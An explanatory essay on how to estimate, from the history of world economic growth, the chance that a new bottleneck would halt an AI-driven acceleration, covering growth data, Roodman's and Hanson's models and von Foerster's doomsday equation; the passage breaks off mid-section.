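# How often new limits to growth have appeared as the world economy accelerated, and how to estimate the rate

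## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its growth rate rose over most of the past ten thousand years and is now perhaps a hundred times what it was among early farmers, but it stopped rising during the twentieth century. If growth could speed up again, for instance because machines take over human work, we need to ask how likely it is that a new limit would soon stop the acceleration, and whether we can estimate that probability from history.

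In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for and against the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. One argument against it is that production would run short of something other than labour. Before looking at particular limits, they counted those that had appeared during the past acceleration and inferred a 40% chance that another would appear before growth became ten times faster. This short calculation depends on several ideas from growth economics and forecasting.

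### Output, growth and acceleration

Growth accelerates when the growth rate itself rises, say from 3% to 6% a year. An economy that produces 100 units of goods this year and grows by 3% a year will produce 103 units next year, about 134 after ten years, 200 after about 23 years and 1,000 after 78. Its output will then have risen tenfold, but growth will not have accelerated, because the rate is still 3%.

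| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Years for output to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 | 769 |
| 3% | 23 | 78 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |

Each row of the table is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, above the row before it. The size of an acceleration in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one. A rise from 3% to 30% is one order of magnitude, and a rise from 3% to 9.5% is half of one. An acceleration of 1.5 orders of magnitude multiplies the growth rate by about 32.

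The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Explosive growth is usually defined as growth of 30% a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu add that gross world product (GWP) must exceed its highest previous level by 30%, which excludes rebounds from disasters. An economy that fell from 100 to 60 and recovered to 90 in a year would have grown by 50%, but it would not qualify because it would still be below its previous peak. To illustrate the pace of explosive growth, a post for the foundation Open Philanthropy uses the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

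### The feedback between ideas, output and people

A well-known explanation of the past acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. A better farming technique feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The Open Philanthropy post illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose that every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small early population takes 3,000 years to come up with the first 100. The doubled population takes only 1,000 years to come up with the next 100, and after it doubles again, the next 100 take 300 years. Output rises with population, so its growth speeds up too.

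The loop works only if more output leads to more of the inputs that produce it. Economists call an input accumulable if investing output increases its stock. Machines are the clearest example, because a society that produces more can build more of them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the long report behind the post, treats labour, capital and technology as all accumulable before the late nineteenth century. In its account, more food supported more people, and more people produced more technology.

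Unlike the other two inputs, many people can use the same idea at once. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can copy every existing factory and so double output without any new idea. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it makes the growth rate rise. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output and c measures how strongly output responds when all the accumulable inputs grow together. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is proportional to Y^(c−1). The growth rate is constant if c = 1. If c = 1.5, for example, an economy that has become a hundred times larger grows ten times as fast.

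New ideas also get harder to find, which pulls c down, so it matters a lot whether labour is accumulable. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if the returns to scale on accumulable physical inputs and a measure of how far extra research raises productivity add up to more than 1. They take a value of about 0.32 for the second number from American data. When both labour and capital can grow with output, the first number is about 1, and the sum is about 1.32. If only capital can, the first number is about 0.33, the capital share given in Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and the sum is about 0.65. Growth can continue in such an economy as long as the number of workers or the level of technology rises for other reasons, but the loop no longer speeds it up.

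An input with a small share can therefore stay fixed without breaking the loop, if other inputs can partly replace it. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%, which would leave the sum at about 1.27. Labour's share is far too large for the loop to continue if labour stays fixed. Davidson argues that the acceleration ended in the twentieth century because, after the demographic transition, societies no longer had more children as they got richer, so more output no longer led to more labour.

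Davidson thought this feedback probably played an important part in history, though the evidence is thin. He cites economist Michael Kremer's work on five regions long isolated from one another, whose ranking by technological level in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Most papers on very long-run growth favour a different account, in which a change in the structure of the economy around the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate once. If that is right, there was no steady acceleration for a limit to interrupt, and the past is weaker evidence of what would happen if the feedback resumed.

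### Why the question arises for AI

AI is relevant because it might make labour accumulable again. The Open Philanthropy post describes a thought experiment in which someone gives a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them, then gives out another billion, and so on. Once the world has ten billion, another billion hardly raises output because there are too few people to use them. If AI systems could do any work a person can do with a laptop, investors could add users along with the machines. More AI systems would then produce more ideas, which would make AI systems better and cheaper.

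Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme case, in which machines can replace people in everything. The speed of growth then depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number stays fixed, output grows at a constant rate, which is high if the number is high. If technology keeps raising the number, growth accelerates. In their illustration, the number of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

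Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how fast a digital workforce might grow. They calculated that each digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, a simple model with no technological progress yields growth above 30% a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done. The result is sensitive to the brain estimate. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at the hardware prices of the time, though they expected those prices to keep falling.

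None of these calculations rules out a limit that the model omits. Forecasts about AI research, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI, have the same gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency, which let the same computers run more automated researchers, to "population growth for AI labor". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that, after full automation, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if returns to research hold up and no other bottlenecks emerge. A base rate for new bottlenecks is an attempt to estimate the probability that such conditions hold.

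Economists disagree a good deal about how much such conditions matter. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters. They found that the experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, published under the same title, gives an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Some economists pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the years it takes to build power plants, and some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth,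 since none ever has.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an extreme scenario in which American growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, but they attach no probability to it. Even in that scenario, physical tasks hold back research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Someone who expects a new limit to appear early will hold a view closer to that of the surveyed economists.

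### Forecasting from a record

Economists often call any scarce input that holds back output a bottleneck. How much it holds back output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that in AI research, a shortage of human researchers matters if AI can do only some parts of the work, but matters much less if AI can do nearly all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu count bottlenecks in a narrower sense, as constraints that stop the growth rate from rising further, whether or not output keeps growing. For example, a bakery chain that has been expanding faster every year meets such a bottleneck when it comes to depend on a supply of trained bakers that grows by 5% a year. The chain can still open new shops, but its growth rate can't keep rising.

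The remaining terms come from forecasting. A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of opportunity. A bus that came late on 20 of the last 100 mornings has a base rate of one late arrival in five mornings. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. Someone waiting in the snow might prefer to count only snowy mornings. Exposure is the amount of opportunity over which the events occurred, such as the kilometres a cyclist rode between punctures. Measuring the cyclist's exposure in months instead would give a different forecast for a summer of long rides. Erdil and Besiroglu use acceleration as their exposure, so a century of steady growth adds no exposure, even if the world becomes much richer.

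An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, without a model of the case at hand. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen might ask their neighbours how long their kitchens took. An inside view is a forecast based on the particular causes in the case at hand, which the couple would make by adding up the days for plumbing, tiling and cabinets.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the two terms with Amos Tversky, learned the difference from hard experience. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making in the 1970s. After a year of good progress, the members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About four in ten had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along but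 had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. The team took eight years to finish the book.

Kahneman called the closeness of that match a fluke. He argued only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should start there and adjust for what is special about the case. The curriculum expert could think of quite a few comparable teams, but the world economy has only one history of growth, with perhaps one bottleneck in it, so the starting point is much less secure.

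### The steps of the estimate

An estimate of this kind goes through six steps.

1. Measure the acceleration. This means choosing a start and an end date, finding the growth rate at each, and converting the ratio into orders of magnitude.
2. Decide what counts as a bottleneck, preferably before looking at the cases, and check whether the end of population growth that rises with output meets the definition.
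3. Count the other candidates, such as land, energy, materials and ideas, by the same test.
4. Turn the count and the exposure into a probability for the stretch ahead, which for explosive growth is about one order of magnitude. With one event or none on record, the answer depends heavily on the formula.
5. Repeat the exercise with other reference classes. In an interview excerpt in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman suggests using more than one, and thinking further if their statistics disagree.
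6. Adjust the result for evidence about particular constraints. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for land, energy and capital, and ended with a substantially lower probability than the record alone had given them.

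## Measuring how far growth has accelerated

The size of the acceleration depends on the growth rates chosen for its start and end. According to Davidson, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, an acceleration of two orders of magnitude. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a smaller figure, 1.5 orders of magnitude "since the agricultural era", but don't name a data series or a start date. The same data can give either figure, or others from about 1 to almost 3 orders of magnitude, depending mostly on where the measurement starts.

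### Estimating output before there were records

Davidson's milestones come from a GWP series that David Roodman compiled at Open Philanthropy. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives the series from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with three rougher figures reaching back to one million BCE. Nobody recorded world output for most of that time, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. In 1990 dollars, four million people at $400 a year each make $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, and 7.6 billion people at $9,663 each make $73.6 trillion for 2019.

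The population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Scholars infer such numbers from ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from how many people a given kind of farming can feed. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, but added, "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020). Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because the scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures.

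Roodman based his income series on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and more often after that. For 10,000 BCE he used $400, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Between those dates he assumed that income rose and fell with population. This assumption can be wrong over short periods. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

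The other long series have similar weaknesses. Brad De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when incomes were higher. He used that relationship to infer incomes from population growth back to one million BCE. Roodman doubts that a pattern from a period when people were escaping subsistence applies to the long period when most people lived near it. For the first thousand years CE, De Long estimates that income rose from $404 to $494, while Maddison estimates that it fell slightly. Michael Kremer mostly avoided the problem by assuming a fixed subsistence income, so output moved with population.

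Estimates of early growth therefore depend mainly on guesses about population. In Roodman's series, population grew about 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person less than doubled. Revisions to the income data change little. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised the figures for Western Europe. This raises estimated world income per person in 1500 from $566 to $625, and average GWP growth over the preceding fifteen centuries from 0.077% to 0.083% a year.

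### Choosing a start

The average growth rate between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two outputs, divided by the number of years. In Roodman's data, GWP rose from $78.4 billion in the year 1 to $274 billion in 1500. It grew by a factor of 3.5 over 1,499 years, an average of 0.083% a year. A rise from 0.083% to 3% is a factor of 36, and the base-10 logarithm of 36 is about 1.6. The same calculation for other starting periods gives a wide range of exposures.

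| Starting point | Growth per year at the start | Acceleration up to 3% a year, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BCE | 0.0003% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.005% | 2.8 |
| Davidson's first milestone, around 5000 BCE | 0.03% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.039% | 1.9 |
| 1 to 1500 CE | 0.083% | 1.6 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.31% | 1.0 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84% | 0.6 |

An exposure of 1.5 would require a starting growth rate of about 0.095%. That is close to the average for the years 1 to 1500, so Erdil and Besiroglu probably had in mind the usual growth of a settled farming economy. If "since the agricultural era" means since people began to farm, 1.5 is too low, and the record supports a value between 2 and 2.8.

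The starting period also has to be long. In Roodman's series, GWP does not grow between 200 and 500 or between 1200 and 1300, and it shrinks in the fourteenth century. Measuring acceleration from one of those periods would mean dividing by a growth rate that is zero or negative. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé 2026) dates the take-off of growth to about 1700 and describes the thousands of years before it as a stagnant economy with zero growth. Taken literally, that makes the acceleration infinite, so no base rate per order of magnitude can be calculated.

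Milestones have a related weakness, because they record the first time growth passes a threshold even if it then falls back. By Roodman's published figures, growth averaged 0.31% a year in the eleventh century, well before Davidson's date of 1400. It reached 0.37% in the fifteenth century and fell to 0.13% in the seventeenth. The eleventh-century figure is itself partly a product of the method. Population growth accounts for 0.19 percentage points of it, and the rest comes from an income figure for 1100 that Roodman interpolated.

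### Choosing an end

The date of the last milestone is also uncertain. In the published series, growth averaged 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1913 and 2.2% from 1913 to 1940, and it passed 3% only after 1950. It averaged 4.7% in the 1950s, 5.0% in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s, 3.1% in the two decades after that, and 3.6% from 2010 to 2019.

So acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, though people date the stop differently. Davidson dates it to about 1900, because output per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since then. Growth in total world output also depends on poorer countries catching up and on population growth, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of De Long's series, found that acceleration slowed substantially over the twentieth century, and that growth rates fell in the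 last decades of that century and the early years of the twenty-first. The usual explanation is the demographic transition.

The choice of end date changes exposure only modestly. Relative to its average for the years 1 to 1500, growth had accelerated by 1.4 orders of magnitude by the period 1870 to 1913, and by 1.8 at its peak in the 1960s.

Some of the modern figures are also disputable, because standard statistics may miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. De Long made a rough allowance for this by quadrupling the growth in output between 1800 and 2000. That would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, or less than a tenth of an order of magnitude if growth was otherwise 3%. Roodman omitted this adjustment because goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much.

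### What the errors do to the result

The errors in the early figures are large. HYDE, a database of past population and land use for climate modelling, lists an uncertainty of 1% for its population figures for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman used these ranges to give the older data less weight, though HYDE gives no probability that the true values fall within them.

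A single error at the edge of the stated range could remove almost all the evidence that growth sped up during the farming era before 1500. Suppose the world had 294 million people in the year 1, 75% more than the 168 million in Roodman's series, and nothing else changes. Growth from 1 to 1500 then falls from 0.083% to 0.046% a year, while growth over the ten thousand years before that rises from 0.039% to 0.045%, which makes the two rates almost equal.

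The exposure is less sensitive because it is a logarithm. A starting rate that is wrong by a factor of two changes it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The acceleration from the growth rate of the years 1 to 1500 up to 3% is 1.8 orders of magnitude with the larger population, and 1.2 with a population 75% smaller than Roodman's.

The exposure measured from the earliest start is much less robust. The growth rate of 0.005% for 10,000 to 5000 BCE comes almost entirely from a rise in population from four million to five million. If there were already five million people in 10,000 BCE, growth was close to zero and the exposure rises from 2.8 to 4.2. If there were two million, it falls to 2.2. Nobody knows the population of 10,000 BCE to within a million, so the higher exposures deserve little confidence, even if they are the literal answer to how far growth has accelerated since farming began.

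### Did growth speed up steadily?

Kremer and Roodman both describe the record as one long acceleration, in which a larger economy tends to grow faster. In simplified form, Roodman's model is the earlier growth equation with B in place of c − 1, so the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is GWP. The full model also includes a decay term and random shocks. The effects of these shocks carry forward, so a plague or a lucky invention can change the timing of everything that follows.

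A B of 0 means steady growth, any B above 0 means that growth accelerates, and a B of 1 means that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast.

The estimate holds up fairly well when the data change. Roodman got 0.49 when he lowered all the GWP figures in line with HYDE's error ranges, which cut the old figures far more than the recent ones, and 0.62 when he raised them in the same way. De Long's series gave 0.52, and using annual data after 1950 gave 0.43. AI Impacts got roughly 0.5 to 0.75 from De Long's data. The series share most of their early population figures, so the results are not independent confirmations, and the tests would not reveal an error common to all the series.

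Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that there is very weak evidence that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most of the data series he examined did not clearly show the pattern, and the most reliable ones were at least weakly in tension with it. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a trend since the beginning of farming.

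He also questioned the theory behind the trend. Kremer's model may no longer predict this kind of acceleration if one of its main parameters comes from more recent data. It also probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times, because farmers also produced more by clearing land and adopting crops and animals from elsewhere.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero. This is a fair correction, because growth can accelerate by two orders of magnitude with a B of 0.55 as well as with a B of 1. But the early data don't establish that B is above zero. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population figures up to 1700, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady growth. Roodman's own statistical test firmly rejects a constant growth rate for the whole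 of history, but that result fits Garfinkel's alternative, slow growth followed by a single rise, equally well.

Garfinkel had also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before, including radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains from a period to estimate how many people lived then. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that these data often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. If so, growth in the early centuries CE may not have been unusually fast. But Christiano did not trust the method for comparing growth rates across periods when people changed how they lived and what they made, as they did when farming began, because such changes also alter what people leave behind.

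Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, and that losing them should make everyone less certain. He still preferred the account of steady acceleration, because growth clearly kept rising after 1500, where the data are better, and because a model with several separate phases has more numbers to adjust and so should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel did not think the later data could settle the matter, because a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, favors acceleration but describes the fit as "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

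Roodman's model also has problems with the modern period. He reports that when he used only the data up to 1700 to simulate many possible paths forward, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after he had updated the model with the growth that came before them. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicted. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so three high ones in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the past.

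The model also can't be right indefinitely, because if B is above zero, output eventually becomes infinite. Roodman's median date for this is 2047. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth has fallen by half since its peak in 1968. Roodman takes the infinite output as a sign that something the model leaves out, such as natural resources or the time it takes to adopt an invention, must become important first.

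### Separate phases of growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a few long phases, each with its own constant growth rate. A new way of producing things starts as a tiny, faster-growing part of the economy. For a long time it barely affects the total, but once it makes up most of the economy, the whole economy grows at its pace.

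Hanson fitted this idea to De Long's output series, with newer population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE. He tried one version that added the phases together and another that let them blend, so that a transition could be sudden or gradual.

| Phase | Doubling time of output when phases add | Doubling time of output when phases blend |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
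| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transitional phase | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In both versions, farming takes over between 4900 and 4700 BCE. In the first version, a transitional phase with a 58-year doubling time takes over in 1730, and industry follows in 1903. Hanson found no natural interpretation for the transitional phase, and thought it was there mainly because simple addition makes the shift from farming to industry too abrupt. The first version had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve. Christiano's warning about extra parameters applies here, so the better fit is only mild evidence for phases.

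Since doubling time falls as growth rises, the ratio of two doubling times gives the acceleration between phases. From farming to industry, the ratio is 860 years to 15 years, or about 57, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude. The blended version gives 2.2, but that includes growth that has never happened. Its industrial doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year. In Hanson's fit, the industrial phase overtakes the old economy in 2020, but world growth in 2025 was still 3.5%. The acceleration from the blended version's farming phase to a growth rate of 3% is 1.6 orders of magnitude, close to the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use.

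Including the hunting phase would add about another 2.4 orders of magnitude. AI Impacts notes that growth rates in De Long's full series range over five orders of magnitude. The data for this earlier period are even worse, although a longer record seems attractive when there is so little to count. De Long's population figures for before 10,000 BCE were forty-year-old speculations from a single source, and the estimates that replaced them are no more reliable. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in one of the estimates that Hanson used instead: multiplying its stated area by its stated density gives 9.65 million people, but the source gives half a million. Roodman also prefers not to begin before language, because only with language could an idea spread much faster than the descendants of the people who had it.

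If growth accelerated steadily, orders of magnitude are a natural unit of exposure, because the economy was always moving towards faster growth and a new limit could have stopped it at any point. A forecaster can then start the record at almost any date, as long as the count of limits covers the same period. On this reading, an exposure of about 2 orders of magnitude since early farming is reasonable, and 1.5 is a little low.

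If growth came in phases, nearly all the exposure since farming began comes from one transition. Thousands of years of farming added none because growth was not accelerating, and then a few centuries added about 1.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Dividing that jump into smaller units assumes that an economy could have stopped partway through it, and the record has no example of one that did. It may make more sense to count transitions. There has been one since farming began and two since hunting began. The tenfold acceleration to explosive growth would then be only part of a transition. Hanson calculated that output would double every one to three weeks if the next jump were as large as the earlier ones.

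The two readings also differ on the twentieth century. Under steady acceleration, the lack of acceleration in recent decades is an interruption that needs explaining. In Hanson's account, steady growth is normal between transitions, and industrial economies may have stopped accelerating for the same reason that farming economies did not accelerate for thousands of years. In that case, the record contains the exposure but perhaps no bottleneck.

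## Deciding what counts as a bottleneck: the case of population

Erdil and Besiroglu count only one bottleneck, population growth. They name it as an example and move straight to the calculation, so anyone repeating the count has to infer from this one case what else would qualify. This is difficult because people often confuse two different limits on population, and some economists explain the end of the acceleration without referring to population at all.

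### How more output stopped producing more people

For most of history, extra output led to population growth, and after a few generations the average person ate no better than before. Britain after the Black Death shows this effect in both directions. According to the Slate Star Codex blog post *1960* (2019), population fell and income per person rose from about 1350 to 1450. Over the next century, population began to recover and incomes fell again.

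According to Davidson, from about 1880 higher output no longer led to larger populations in the richest countries, because couples began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Higher output instead made people richer and better educated.

Population growth in the world as a whole kept rising for another eighty years or so, because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in many poorer countries while birth rates stayed high. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) cites United Nations estimates that put the peak in 1963, at just over 2% a year. Roodman's figures put it five years later. Women had more than five children on average in the 1960s and now have 2.3, according to Our World in Data. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that fertility is already too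 low to keep the population constant in the long run. The population will still rise for decades because so many people are young, and the United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known forecast that this change overturned comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and so work together against nature. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

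"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper published in 1960, puts the yearly growth rate of world population at 0.99 divided by the number of years left until a date in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The equation matched historical population estimates to within about 7%. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

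The equation implies annual population growth of 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The population would have passed 25 billion by 2020, according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Two years after the paper appeared, the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable.

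In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern said that the population equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The equation gives about 5.5 billion people for that year, close to the actual figure. Population had grown faster than the equation implied in the 1960s, and this early lead hid the later slowdown for a while. The growth rate began to fall about thirty years before the number of people departed noticeably from the equation, so anyone dating a bottleneck should look at growth rates rather than totals.

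Observers at the time proposed several limits to population growth. Many people feared famine, especially after Paul and Anne Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. Von Foerster and his colleagues dismissed famine and joked that people would be "squeezed to death" instead. Demographers objected that population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. In the end, people chose to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs.

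The paper partly addressed that possibility. It ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the average family to a little over two children, and suggested heavy taxes on larger families as one method. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant the forecast as a tongue-in-cheek call to act before finite resources stopped population growth. Average fertility has since fallen almost to the proposed level without any worldwide control.

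Famine and crowding got most of the attention, while the limit that was about to matter seemed like something governments would have to impose. This is a fair argument for using a base rate, which allows for limits that nobody has thought of or taken seriously. But it is only one case, and a memorable one, so it shouldn't be given too much weight.

### The ceiling and the choice

Population growth has a biological ceiling. If every woman raised six children to adulthood and generations were 25 years apart, the population would triple every 25 years, growing about 4.4% a year. Some populations might grow a little faster, but not ten times faster. The choice to have fewer children is a separate limit that can hold growth far below the ceiling.

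Slate Star Codex describes a theory of Christiano's in which the biological ceiling on population growth was the first limit to take effect. In this theory, technology in England began to improve faster than people could multiply around 1650, so for the first time some of the gains went into higher incomes. The evidence for this is weak. England's population did not grow between 1660 and 1700, which the post attributes to plague. People in north-western Europe also married late, which limited the number of children they had. Disease and late marriage seem to have kept English population growth well below the biological ceiling, though that ceiling was lower when so many children died.

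Even if Christiano is right about 1650, the ceiling did not stop the acceleration. The growth rate of total output kept rising for another 250 years in Britain and 300 in the world, though the ceiling changed what people did with extra output. Machines made up for only some of the missing people because, as the post puts it, "tractors can’t invent things".

The choice to have fewer children was therefore the first of the two to stop growth from accelerating. World population growth peaked at about half the 4.4% in the example above. Under von Foerster's equation, it would not have reached 4.4% until about 2004, and by then fertility had been falling for decades.

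World output grew by 5% a year in the 1960s, faster than population could have grown even if every family had six surviving children. If people had kept turning all their extra output into children, they would soon have reached the biological limit on population growth. The record shows only one limit because people stopped doing so before they reached the second. Counting only observed limits therefore gives too low a total when limits come close together.

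Erdil and Besiroglu seem to mean the ceiling on how fast population can grow when they compare population to other inputs with "intrinsic timescales". A forecaster who treats that ceiling as the bottleneck would naturally look for similar cases among physical limits on how fast something can be built or grown. If the bottleneck is instead people's choice to have fewer children, similar cases include other changes in what people want as they get richer, which are much harder to predict.

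### Why growth levelled off

When population stopped responding to output, growth settled at a roughly constant rate. It did not stop. The usual explanation is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives technology but the long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A simple version has one equation:

growth rate of technology = c × R / A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, c is a constant and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The value of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu take from American data corresponds to a φ of about 3, if twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. A society then needs eight times as many researchers (2^3) each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

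The growth rate is steady when the number of researchers grows φ times as fast as technology. Each case in the table starts with a growth rate of 2% a year and uses the equation with φ = 3.

| Number of researchers | Growth of technology at the start | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Grows by 3% a year | 2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Grows by 6% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
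| Rises 32-fold whenever technology doubles | 2% | 10% | Infinite after 25 years |

The last row represents the old feedback loop. Suppose output can buy both people and machines, and the only fixed input is land, which accounts for a fifth of output. Doubling technology doubles output at first. The extra output then supports more people and machines, which produce still more, until output is 2^(1/0.2), or 32, times its old level. If research grows in proportion, it rises by far more than the required eightfold, so growth accelerates. If output can buy only machines, which account for about a third of output, output ends up just 2.8 times as large. This is well short of the eightfold increase required, so the feedback fades.

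The last row also requires the number of researchers to grow by 10% a year at the start and by 50% a year after two decades, faster than any human population could grow. In this model, long-run growth rises in proportion to the growth rate of the number of researchers. If people had kept having large families, population growth could perhaps have doubled from its peak before it hit the ceiling, which would have added only about 0.3 orders of magnitude of acceleration.

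Twentieth-century economies were closer to the middle rows. Population was still growing, and a rising share of people went into research, so the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person in the leading economies rose by a steady 2% a year. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains this steady rise. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the highest long-run growth rates of output, around 3% a year, are close to the highest rates of population growth, as the model predicts. The match is loose, but it is some evidence for the model.

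The same model predicts that growth will slow as population growth falls, unless the share of people in research keeps rising. The limit that first stopped the acceleration would then also lower the growth rate. Both effects, spread over two centuries, still count as one bottleneck.

### Other explanations of the levelling

If the acceleration was a single transition, the number of new bottlenecks may be zero. Davidson describes a model by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which early producers depend on a fixed amount of land. Once technology has improved enough, firms switch to methods that need much less land, and growth rises to a higher rate and stays there.

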